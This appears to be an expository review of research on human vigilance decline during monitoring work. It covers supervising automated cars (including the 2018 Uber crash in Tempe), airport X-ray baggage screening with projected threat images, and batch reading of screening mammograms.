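Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked 22 young adults to supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Participants had to look at vehicles stopped at intersections and press a button on the steering wheel if one was in a dangerous position. The automation could not detect these hazards. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a press release about the experiment, reports that participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also tended to react more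 slowly over time, and described the task as difficult and stressful. False alarms stayed about the same.

In a follow-up that Rice University (2019) publicized, the same researchers tested whether a more demanding task makes drivers miss more hazards. Sixty licensed drivers, averaging about 20 years old, supervised a car that traveled at 60 miles per hour along a straight, foggy road. Half passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and half every four seconds. The critical signals were the 5.33% of these vehicles that stuck out 15 inches into the driver's lane. The researchers also varied whether the vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road or appeared on either side at random.

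Drivers detected more hazards when vehicles came at the slower rate and when they knew which side to look at. Hazards were equally prevalent at both rates, so their rarity does not explain the difference between the rates. Detection fell significantly between the first ten minutes and the second, then did not change significantly. The decline from the first ten minutes to the last was largest (20%) among drivers who had the faster rate and did not know which side to look at, and smallest (6%) among those who had the slower rate and did know. On average, drivers rated the workload well above the midpoint of the scale, and they were more distressed after the drive than before it.

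Greenlee and his coauthors concluded that the task overloads drivers and exhausts their attention. The overall detection rates fit that explanation, but they would also fit any theory in which harder tasks cause more errors. A steeper decline on the harder task would be stronger evidence that the task exhausts attention. The 20% and 6% figures suggest a steeper decline, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With only 15 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

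The task was also much more like a laboratory vigilance task than an ordinary drive. Hazards were unusually frequent, at about one or two a minute. Each vehicle was visible for only about a third of a second, whereas a real obstacle usually becomes easier to see as the car approaches. Fraser had found no decline when his signals stayed visible for more than two seconds. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found that the tasks had little in common with those used to show the classic vigilance decrement. In one experiment by Szalma and colleagues, detection stayed steady as people moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene, though realism does not always prevent a decline.

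### Caution or lost ability

False alarms also fell in the 2019 experiment, and the drivers became more cautious about reporting hazards. One likely reason is that 10% of the vehicles in the four-minute practice drive were dangerous, almost twice the proportion in the main drive. Drivers may have started the main drive expecting too many hazards.

For a driver with a d′ of 3, the criterion that minimizes errors is about 0.73 when the prevalence of hazards is 10% and 0.96 when it is 5.33%. If the driver fully adjusted to the lower prevalence, the hit rate would drop from about 78% to 71% and the false-alarm rate from about 1.3% to 0.7%. Learning how rare the hazards were could therefore explain a decline of about seven percentage points in the hit rate with no loss of ability.

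The researchers acknowledged that practice could have made the drivers more cautious, but argued that this could not explain why their sensitivity also fell. But they measured sensitivity with A′, which in the example above drops from about 0.94 to 0.92 even though d′ stays at 3. The experiment shows that drivers missed more hazards as time passed, but it is weak evidence that they became worse at recognizing hazards.

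### Comparison with manual driving

Neither experiment included manual driving, so neither could show whether automation caused the decline. The same researchers later compared manual and automated driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024). According to the summary in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), performance did not change over time when people drove manually, but when they supervised the automation, they made more false alarms and became less able to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones.

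This is better evidence of lost ability than the 2019 result, because greater reluctance to report hazards would have reduced false alarms. But inattentive drivers who sometimes pressed the button at random could have produced the same pattern. False alarms stayed level in one of the three experiments, fell in another and rose in the other, so drivers' readiness to report a hazard does not seem to change in a consistent direction.

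Manual drivers can also drive worse as time passes. In *Mind the road*, a simulator study that recorded brain activity, signs of fatigue increased during both manual driving and supervision but were stronger during supervision. Manual drivers strayed more from their lane as the drive went on. Automation may therefore worsen a decline that long drives cause anyway.

### Questions during the drive

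If drivers' vigilance declines because they have too little to do, a second task might help, but if it declines because they are overloaded, a second task should make it worse. Mishler and Chen tested this in *Boring but Demanding* with 117 people, who watched a 45-minute video of a simulated automated drive and responded when an oncoming vehicle crossed the center line. One group also answered occasional general-knowledge questions, another answered questions about the road that required them to search the scene, and a third had no questions.

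Overall, hits and sensitivity declined, responses slowed and the criterion shifted. The decline was smaller in the group with general-knowledge questions than in the other two. A simple underload theory predicts that both kinds of question will help, and that questions about the road will help more because they are more engaging. A simple overload theory predicts that both will do harm. Mishler and Chen concluded that disengagement and depletion both contribute. Occasional questions may relieve boredom, provided they do not draw the driver's eyes away from what needs monitoring.

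This result does not justify watching television or using a phone while supervising a car. The questions were spoken, brief and infrequent, so drivers could keep their eyes on the road. In an earlier study by Miller and colleagues, described by Mishler and Chen, drivers who read or watched videos were less likely to become drowsy than those who only supervised. But those drivers had 20 seconds' notice before they had to take over, which the driver of a partially automated car cannot count on.

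### Attention on real roads

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with partial automation. The drivers also did a separate detection task, and the researchers compared their response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance on the task declined more over time with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attribute the differences between cars to the design of their controls and displays.

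The experiment shows that the greater decline under automation also occurs outside simulators. However, slower responses in an added task do not measure how many road hazards a driver would miss, because a driver might neglect that task to concentrate on traffic.

Eye movements show more directly whether drivers are watching the road. Eddine and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% when the automation was on, so time spent looking elsewhere rose by half, from 24% to 36%. These are averages, so they do not show whether drivers looked away more as a trip went on.

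In a simulator experiment, Eddine and colleagues tracked the eyes of 27 people during two ten-minute drives, one manual and one automated, then gave them a surprise memory test on the billboards they had passed. People were more likely to look at a billboard, and to recognize it later, if they had passed it with the automation on. They looked at billboards less toward the end of the automated drive but remembered the later ones as well as the earlier ones. Automation seems to have freed some of their attention for the scenery, at least during a short drive with nothing to respond to.

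Vasta and Biondi (2025) mention preliminary crash data suggesting that drivers who use automated driving systems disengage from driving more often than manual drivers. Crash records alone cannot establish how much the automation contributes, because people often use it on different roads and longer trips than when they drive manually.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car by adding its own driving system to a Volvo SUV. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

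Uber designed the system to do all the driving on mapped routes, so it was more ambitious than partial automation. But it was still under development, and an operator had to supervise it from the driver's seat. Her duties were to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

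Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed low in the center console. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down toward it 34% of the time while the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The table shows the final seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
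|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
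| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing sudden braking. The system gave no alert during that second because Uber expected the operator to recognize the emergency herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

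The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

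Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. It prohibited phone use and had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

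Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, to avoid conflicts between the two. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, those features prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

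The crash shows a failure to monitor the car and to supervise that monitoring, but it is not a measurement of the vigilance decrement. The operator had started the show before the car reached a public road, and her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on an earlier lap of the route. This makes it less likely that the crash resulted from a gradual decline in her attention over the roughly 19 minutes that the car had been driving itself. The NTSB reported what share of the whole trip she spent looking away, but not whether that share increased. It also found no evidence of fatigue.

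### Attention alerts

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person in each car and installed a camera system to monitor the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The NTSB said these changes began to address the lack of oversight, but it did not measure how much they improved attention or how long any improvement lasted.

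The Tempe timeline gives some idea of what such a system could have done. If the chime had been set to sound after three seconds, it would have sounded seven times in the last three minutes, the last time about three seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's braking analysis, the operator needed to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. That would have left her about one second to look up, recognize the danger and press the pedal. Earlier in the trip, she had taken three seconds to respond to an alert that the system was disengaging.

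The final chime might therefore have come too late to prevent the crash. The earlier ones could have helped more, by leading her to put the phone away or prompting a supervisor to intervene. A 26.5-second look down would have triggered a report long before the car reached the pedestrian.

A system can also check whether drivers are holding the steering wheel, but this is a weaker measure of their attention. In test-track research, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel neither made them steer earlier in response to a hazard nor prevented crashes. By contrast, drivers took over safely when the automation prompted them before the hazard came into view. Their performance was similar to that after a long period of manual driving and did not seem to depend on how long the automation had been on, at least for periods under 15 minutes. Such a prompt removes the need for drivers to notice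 the failure themselves, but only if the system can detect its own limits in time.

A gaze camera is better suited to catching visual distraction than the lapses that occur in vigilance experiments, because a driver can face the road and think about something else without triggering the chime. The drivers in the 2019 simulator study had handed over their phones and had nothing to do but watch for hazards, yet they missed more hazards as time passed.

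After the crash, Uber also cut the time operators could drive before a mandatory break from 4.5 hours to two, and limited them to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. In the 2019 experiment, detection had already declined by the second ten-minute period, so a break every two hours would come too late to prevent that kind of decline.

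## Screening baggage X-rays at airports

Airport screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of bags, almost never see a bomb or gun that a passenger is trying to smuggle. In the earlier examples, by contrast, one bag in fifty contained a weapon. Screeners judge a new image every few seconds, usually for about 20 minutes, and then rotate to another task, such as searching bags by hand.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires this rotation. People who screen cabin baggage must normally not review images for more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then spend at least 10 minutes without reviewing any. They may do other work during that time. The rule applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Two amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449*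 (2026), left it unchanged.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, write that the 20-minute limit has no clear empirical basis. It probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, where performance often drops within the first half hour. But as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in those experiments are brief, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on. A two-second lapse in attention may only delay the screener by two seconds, but on Mackworth's clock it could mean missing a double jump.

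### Missing threats because they are rare

Screeners can miss threats from the first minute of a stint simply because threats are so rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this prevalence effect with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

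People who rarely find a target require more evidence before reporting one, and they spend less time on images that seem empty. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) adds that these people also look at fewer of the objects in each image. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) attributes many misses to people getting used to answering "no" and pressing the key too soon. They can correct many of these errors if they are allowed to change their answer, but that would not help with objects they never looked at.

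Wolfe and three colleagues later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). The trainees searched simulated bags in five blocks. Half the bags in the fourth block contained a threat, compared with at most 5% in each of the others. The trainees detected a larger share of threats in the fourth block. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, although threats had become rare again. Higher prevalence may not have caused all of the improvement, because the trainees received feedback only in the fourth block, and practice could also have helped.

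The prevalence effect and a vigilance decrement can occur in the same session. Suppose a screener would detect 93% of threats if they were common. When threats are rare, the same screener detects 80% at the start of a session and 75% after half an hour. Rarity accounts for 13 percentage points of the loss and time on task for the other 5, and a rest break could restore only those 5.

A loss of vigilance is harder to distinguish from a change in expectations while people are still learning how rare the targets are. Experienced screeners have had months to learn this, so a decline in their performance during a stint is less likely to come from changing expectations.

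The rarity of a particular kind of threat may matter as well as the rarity of threats in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the difference. Airport screeners often stop bags for water bottles and other minor violations, but this may do little to help them spot a bomb.

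### How airports plant threats

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The method also removes the obstacle that made Mackworth's feedback impractical on real patrols, because the employer knows exactly when a fictional threat appears.

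*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works at one European airport. The software has two libraries, one for each type of X-ray machine. Each library contains about 1,000 images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats, with each item shown from four angles. The software selects a passenger's bag at random and adds one of these images to the bag's X-ray at a random position. It does this for 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%.

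The screener does not know which bags the software has selected. When the screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it planted a threat in the image. If it did, the screener inspects the image again without the planted item, because the bag could also contain a real threat. Otherwise, officers search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. The system also notifies screeners when they miss a planted threat.

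For each planted threat, the system records the time, whether the screener detected it, and how long the image was on the screen. Screeners log in individually, so the airport can calculate each screener's hit rate. European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports also use hit rates to decide rewards or penalties.

These records usually do not include a false-alarm rate. The system may count the bags a screener stops, but many of those contain a forbidden liquid or another real violation. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a falling hit rate means that screeners have become worse at detecting threats or less willing to stop bags. Some systems instead insert complete images of prerecorded bags, which can include harmless ones, so researchers can measure false alarms.

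The records also show little about how one person's detection changes within a stint. At seven images a minute, a screener would see about 140 images in 20 minutes, and only four would contain a planted threat. Buser and colleagues calculate that an airport needs roughly 100 planted threats per screener to get even a first indication of who performs better, and considerably more before it bases personnel decisions on the scores. Researchers therefore have to combine many stints to study time on task.

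### Whether planted threats help screeners find real ones

A screener who gets better at finding planted threats will not necessarily find more real ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in the laboratory, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Adding frequent targets did not help people find more of the rare ones. Only bursts of high prevalence with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case.

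A simulation of video surveillance gave more encouraging results. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared. This shows that people detect threats better when threats are more frequent, but not that frequent threats of one kind help people detect rare threats of another kind.

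Covert tests, in which auditors try to smuggle real weapons or imitation bombs through the checkpoint, are closer to the actual job. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 such tests with the same screeners' scores on planted threats. Screeners found the smuggled item in 79% of the tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding it.

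The scores therefore help identify which screeners are better at detecting real items. But the comparison cannot show whether planting threats improved anyone's detection, because every screener worked with the system. An airport could test this by varying the share of bags with planted threats, or switching the system off for some screeners, and comparing covert test results.

A common objection is that screeners learn to recognize the planted images. At this airport, the hit rate for planted threats rose over four years to around 90%, well above the rate in covert tests. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from familiarity with the images and how much from better training or experience. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so some may have stayed in use for all four years.

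However, screeners could not easily have memorized the images. The average screener saw about 690 planted threats a year, drawn from around 2,000 images of perhaps 500 items. If the software chose evenly, a screener would see a given image about once every three years, and a given item, from any angle, once or twice a year. Screeners could more easily learn what planted images have in common.

Some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search images from a large European airport. About one planted threat in six was poorly aligned with the objects around it, such as a bomb at an odd angle to a laptop and belt in the same tray. Screeners detected these threats about 6.5 percentage points more often. Another flaw, where the threat seemed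 to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, had no clear effect on detection.

Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that the airport's miss rate for planted threats would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% if the software aligned every item convincingly. Poor alignment therefore makes screeners look slightly better than they are, but it probably explains only a small part of the gap between miss rates for planted threats and those in covert tests. The covert tests may have used harder items or hiding places.

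Planted threats can also create false confidence. A screener who presses the button and learns that the system planted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend continuing covert tests partly because they remind screeners that a suspicious object may be real.

### Detection during a stint

Because the system records the time of every hit and miss, researchers have also used planted threats to study how detection changes with time on task. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) examined sessions of up to 30 minutes at one airport. Detection fell over a session only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute, the median rate. According to a 2018 newsletter from the Swiss research center CASRA, this decline begins at ten minutes.

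Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, then tested longer stints over four months at an international airport. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others continued with stints of about 20 minutes. The screeners worked in a quiet room near the checkpoint.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) covers 642,035 planted threats shown to 1,482 screeners at a European airport over two years. The screeners worked in stints of 5 to 25 minutes, at the busy checkpoint on some days and in a quiet remote room on others.

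The table shows the percentage of planted threats that screeners detected. For the second and third studies, the percentages are calculated from the published statistical models. They compare detection fairly early in a stint with detection fairly late (one standard deviation before and after the average time on task).

| Study | Longest stint | Lower workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meuter and Lacherez | 30 minutes | Steady | 94% at first, 92% after 20 minutes, 87% after 30 |
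| Buser and colleagues | 60 minutes | 87% to 85% at average workload (not significant) | 87% to 81% |
| Latscha and colleagues | 25 minutes | 87.2% to 86.6% at average workload | 87.1% to 86.3% |

All three studies found a steeper decline at high workload. In the first, the share of planted threats that screeners missed rose from 6% to 13% in half an hour. In the third, the decline was so small that a study of ordinary size would probably not have detected it. The 22 screeners on long stints showed no significant decline at average workload, but they saw only about 6,300 planted threats, too few to rule out a small decline.

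The studies disagree more about how fast screeners can work before their detection declines. Screeners on long stints inspected about seven images a minute on average, well above the 5.4 that counted as a high rate in the first study, yet their detection did not drop significantly. The quiet room is unlikely to explain the difference, because Latscha and colleagues found the same decline over time in the remote room as at the checkpoint. The freedom to stop may have helped, since tired screeners could leave before they missed more threats, but screeners ended only 129 of the 1,170 long stints for reasons of their own. The airports may also have differed in their equipment, passengers and bags, so that seven images a minute at one were no harder than five at the other.

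Workload is also hard to interpret because the researchers did not control it. They measured it as the number of images a screener inspected per minute, which depends partly on how fast the screener chooses to work. Someone who skims the images will have a high workload by this measure and will probably miss more threats, so haste could explain part of the link between workload and misses. An experimenter would have to set the pace to separate the effect of workload from that of haste.

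### Why screeners speed up

Screeners in the four-month study became slightly faster as a stint went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. In the larger study, screeners became quicker to clear bags containing threats they had missed, but took about as long as before to report the threats they found. They seem to have stopped searching sooner when they had not yet seen anything suspicious.

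Both teams explain this with Rubinstein's theory that people unconsciously change how they search to save mental resources. They argue that people who had already run out of resources would not speed up. This counts against a simple depletion theory, though an exhausted screener might also cut a search short. The opportunity-cost theory, in which people reduce their effort as continuing becomes less worthwhile, also fits the results.

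Laboratory studies have found a similar pattern. Buser and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment by Ghylin and colleagues in which professional screeners worked four one-hour blocks. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour, as would be expected if the screeners had become less willing to report a threat.

### Whether 20 minutes is the right limit

In the 2020 experiment by Buser and colleagues, professional screeners inspected images for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. In both groups, false alarms declined after the first 20 minutes and screeners kept getting faster. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) reports no difference in performance between screeners with and without breaks. Those who worked continuously did report more distress,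 which may be a reason to keep the breaks even if detection does not depend on them.

At the airport with the long stints, the group of screeners working long stints detected 85.5% of planted threats, and the group working short ones detected 85.7%. Differences between individuals explained over five times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and the date combined. Better selection and training might therefore prevent more misses than a stricter time limit.

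Buser and colleagues (2023) recommend considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. CASRA (2023) calls this feasible if screeners can stop when their concentration wanes. The long stints lasted only 35 minutes on average, so the study provides less evidence about a full hour. The evidence for a longer limit also comes largely from one research group, which includes CASRA's chairman, Adrian Schwaninger.

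Screeners viewed only about 15% of the images in the four-month study under a high workload, so longer stints would probably cause few extra misses on average. But a smuggler can choose to travel at a busy time, when detection declines most. Airports could reduce that risk by allowing longer stints when few bags are coming through and keeping the 20-minute limit when the checkpoint is busy.

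## Reading mammograms in batches

Breast screening programs record both the real cancers that readers detect and the false alarms they raise, so their data can show whether the vigilance decrement found in laboratories also occurs among skilled professionals doing their normal work. Airport records, by contrast, mostly show how well screeners find planted threats and usually omit false alarms.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England invites women for screening every three years between the ages of 50 and 71. It screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000 (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026). Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally two X-ray views of each breast, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. The readers are radiologists,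 other doctors who specialize in breast care, or radiographers with advanced training. Each must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year.

The readers work through mammograms in batches of about 40 women, and each batch takes 20 to 30 minutes. Recalling a woman who has no cancer is a false alarm. About 3 in every 1,000 women screened develop symptoms and receive a cancer diagnosis before their next screening. *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* estimates that 80% of these interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, so most are not readers' mistakes.

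### The trial of reversed reading order

Both readers normally go through a batch in the same order. If their vigilance declines along the way, the women at the end of the batch get two tired readers. Having one reader start from the other end would give every woman at least one fairly fresh reader.

Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second half, independently of the other reader. If they read in the same order, both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, an average of 5%. If they read in opposite orders, both miss 3% in each half. They would also disagree more often, because the fresher reader would report cancers that the other missed.

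In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this at 46 of England's 80 screening centers, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. A computer randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers knew their own order, but not whether their colleague was using the same one.

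| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 24,681 (4.14%) | 24,894 (4.17%) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. At most centers the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit. But detection was also almost the same in both groups at the 16 centers whose software kept the first reader's decision hidden.

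However, this comparison is a weak test for a vigilance decrement. In the example above, reading in opposite orders raises the share of cancers detected only from 95% to 97%, even though each reader's misses triple during the batch. In the trial, the same improvement would have raised the detection rate from 0.87% to about 0.89%, a difference well within the margin of error. A decline as small as those at airports would have had almost no effect on the detection rate.

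An additional analysis of how the first reader's decisions changed during a batch provides better evidence. The recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth. The odds of detecting a cancer were only about 1% lower for the fortieth woman, with a margin of error from 7% lower to 5% higher. Readers therefore raised fewer false alarms without detecting measurably fewer cancers.

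### Sessions of up to 200 women

Many readers went through several batches in a row. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the time of each decision in the trial to reconstruct these longer sessions, treating any gap of at least 20 minutes as a break. They also added cancers diagnosed within three years of screening, to include those that both readers had missed.

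| Women read since the last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Neither the cancer detection rate nor the share of all cancers detected changed significantly. The median time per woman was 36 seconds, so a typical reader would need two hours for 200 women.

The two readers saw each batch in opposite orders, which helped to rule out the explanation that women early in a batch had more suspicious mammograms. Both readers recalled fewer women as they went on, so the change must have come from the readers.

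Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that programs should let readers examine up to 200 women's mammograms in a batch. But their results do not rule out a modest drop in cancer detection. They estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women. Over 200 women, this adds up to about 8% fewer cancers detected, with a margin of error from about 20% fewer to 3% more.

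Greater caution alone could produce a loss of about that size. Suppose a reader detects 80% of cancers at the start of a session, and 1% of the women have cancer. If the recall rate then drops from 4.66% to 3.24% and d′ stays the same, the false-alarm rate falls from about 3.9% to 2.5% and the hit rate falls to about 74%, a loss of 7%. The researchers suggest that the actual loss may be smaller, because readers begin by recalling women with minimal signs of cancer and can become stricter without missing many cancers.

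### A small decline in Norway

A larger set of readings from Norway does show a decline in detection. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. The table shows the hit and false-alarm rates from their statistical model, and the d′ and criterion calculated from them.

| Position in batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
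|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, so greater caution can account for almost the whole decline. The Norwegian and English results are also closer than they first appear. Between the 10th and the 200th position, the number of cancers Norwegian radiologists detected per 1,000 readings fell from 4.0 to 3.6. This 10% drop is within the English margin of error.

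The Norwegian data have two weaknesses. Backmann and colleagues did not include interval cancers, so they counted a miss only when the other radiologist had flagged the cancer. Radiologists could also change the order of the mammograms. The first three positions had almost twice as many detected cancers per 1,000 readings as positions after the 66th, probably because colleagues had pointed out suspicious cases. The researchers left out those three positions, but if radiologists had moved the most obvious cancers to the front, the remaining ones would have been harder to find. The hit rate could then have fallen without any change in the radiologists.

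If the decline is real, a radiologist at the 150th position in a batch would detect about three fewer cancers per 10,000 readings than at the 10th, but would also raise about 110 fewer false alarms. In Norway, a false alarm first leads to a discussion between radiologists, who often decide not to recall the woman. If one radiologist misses a cancer, the other may still find it.

### Why detection held up

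The English data cannot show whether expertise is the explanation, because every reader was qualified. Laboratory tests suggest that expertise alone does not prevent a decline in detection. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalyzed six studies in which trained readers examined sets of images with unusually many abnormalities. Over 100 chest CT scans, the hit rate fell by 41 percentage points, and experience made no significant difference. Over 100 chest X-rays, it fell by 8 points. It did not fall significantly over 50 mammograms, and it rose by 15 points over 27.

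The CT images also scrolled past at a fixed speed, whereas readers viewed the mammograms at their own pace. This difference fits the idea that people keep detecting signals if they can take as long as they need over each image. But the CT sets were also longer, and readers were looking for a different disease. Airport screeners and Norwegian radiologists also set their own pace, and their detection still declined somewhat. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading explained 17% of the drop in cancers detected. To isolate the effect of pace, researchers would need to have the same readers examine similar mammograms at their own speed and at an imposed one.

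Being able to pause may also have helped, since readers who felt tired could stop. In the 2024 analysis, recall rates and reading times fell in sessions of every length, so the pattern was not caused by faster or more cautious readers choosing longer sessions. But the analysis does not show what would have happened if tired readers had been unable to stop.

Higher prevalence is a less convincing explanation. Planted threats appeared in about 3% of bags in the airport studies, while screening detected cancer in fewer than 1% of the English women. Real bombs are rarer than cancers, but the airport studies measured the detection of planted threats.

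Finally, searching an image that stays on the screen may be different from watching for a brief event. The trial included only mammograms, so it cannot test this explanation either. Baggage screening involves the same kind of search and showed mostly small declines, so this kind of search may limit the decrement without preventing it.

### Breaks and time of day

Breaks affected readers' caution more clearly than their detection of cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already found that seven readers at one center recalled more women among the first ten after a break than among the next ten. In the 2024 analysis, readers' recall rate started at about 5% after breaks of at least eight hours, and at 4.7% when the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. Learned expectations do not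 easily explain such a quick change, or the effect of the rest periods in Mackworth's experiment. Unlike those rest periods, the readers' breaks brought more false alarms and no measurable improvement in detection.

In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) studied breaks during the reading of digital breast tomosynthesis, a slower kind of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. Forty-five NHS readers each examined 40 cases, 19 of them cancers, in just under two hours. The 21 who took a break reported less fatigue and had shorter blinks than the 24 who did not. Both groups judged 87% of cases correctly.

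Among readers who took no break, the median hit rate fell from 100% in the first 20 cases to 90% in the last 20, while among those who took a break it stayed at 92%. The drop was not statistically significant, and each reader saw only about ten cancers in each half, so one extra miss could account for it. The researchers also did not assign breaks at random, and whether readers took one depended mostly on where they worked.

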